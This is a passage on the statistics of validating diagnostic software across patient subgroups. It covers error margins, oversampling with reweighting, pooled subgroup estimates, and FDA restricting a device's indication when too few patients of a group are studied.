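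For software that outputs a number, the objection is also weaker than it looks, because the average error needs far fewer patients than sensitivity does. If individual errors in FFR have a standard deviation of 0.08, the average error in 30 arteries has a margin of:

1.96 × 0.08 / √30 = 0.03

That is enough to detect software that reads 0.05 too low in women, an error that could change the treatment of a patient near 0.80. The calculation can include healthy arteries as well as diseased ones, but the maker should compare men and women at similar levels of disease. It should also report each group's limits of agreement.

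To measure sensitivity precisely in a smaller group, a maker can deliberately recruit more patients from it. Walston and colleagues estimate that measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points takes at least 139 diseased patients of each sex, and that 14 of 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis software may be too small for this. Oversampling one group distorts the overall average, but the maker can correct it by weighting each group's sensitivity by its share of diseased patients in practice. For example, a study with equal numbers of diseased men and women might find sensitivities of 0.92 for men and 0.80 for women, which average 0.86. If women make up 30% of diseased patients in practice, the expected sensitivity is 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.80 ≈ 0.88.

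Statisticians can also steady a small subgroup's result by pooling it with the overall one:

pooled estimate = overall + w × (subgroup − overall)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the subgroup's own result, and τ is the standard deviation of the true sensitivities across subgroups. Suppose the overall sensitivity is 0.89, τ is 0.05, and the software finds disease in 22 of the 30 patients who have it in one subgroup, a sensitivity of 0.73. The pooled estimate is 0.85, because 30 patients provide little evidence of a real problem. If the software had scored 0.73 in 300 patients, the pooled estimate would be 0.76. Pooling reduces false alarms, but it can also hide a fault in a rare group, especially if the statistician assumes too small a value of τ. A maker should publish the raw result and the number of patients beside the pooled estimate, because other researchers need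 both to combine results across studies.

If there are too few patients even for that, FDA can restrict the indication. This works well for children or for arteries that already contain stents, because a doctor can easily recognise those patients and choose another test. It would work poorly for women or for older people with calcified arteries, because they make up much of the population that needs the test. The maker has to recruit enough of them, even if that makes the study larger and more expensive.
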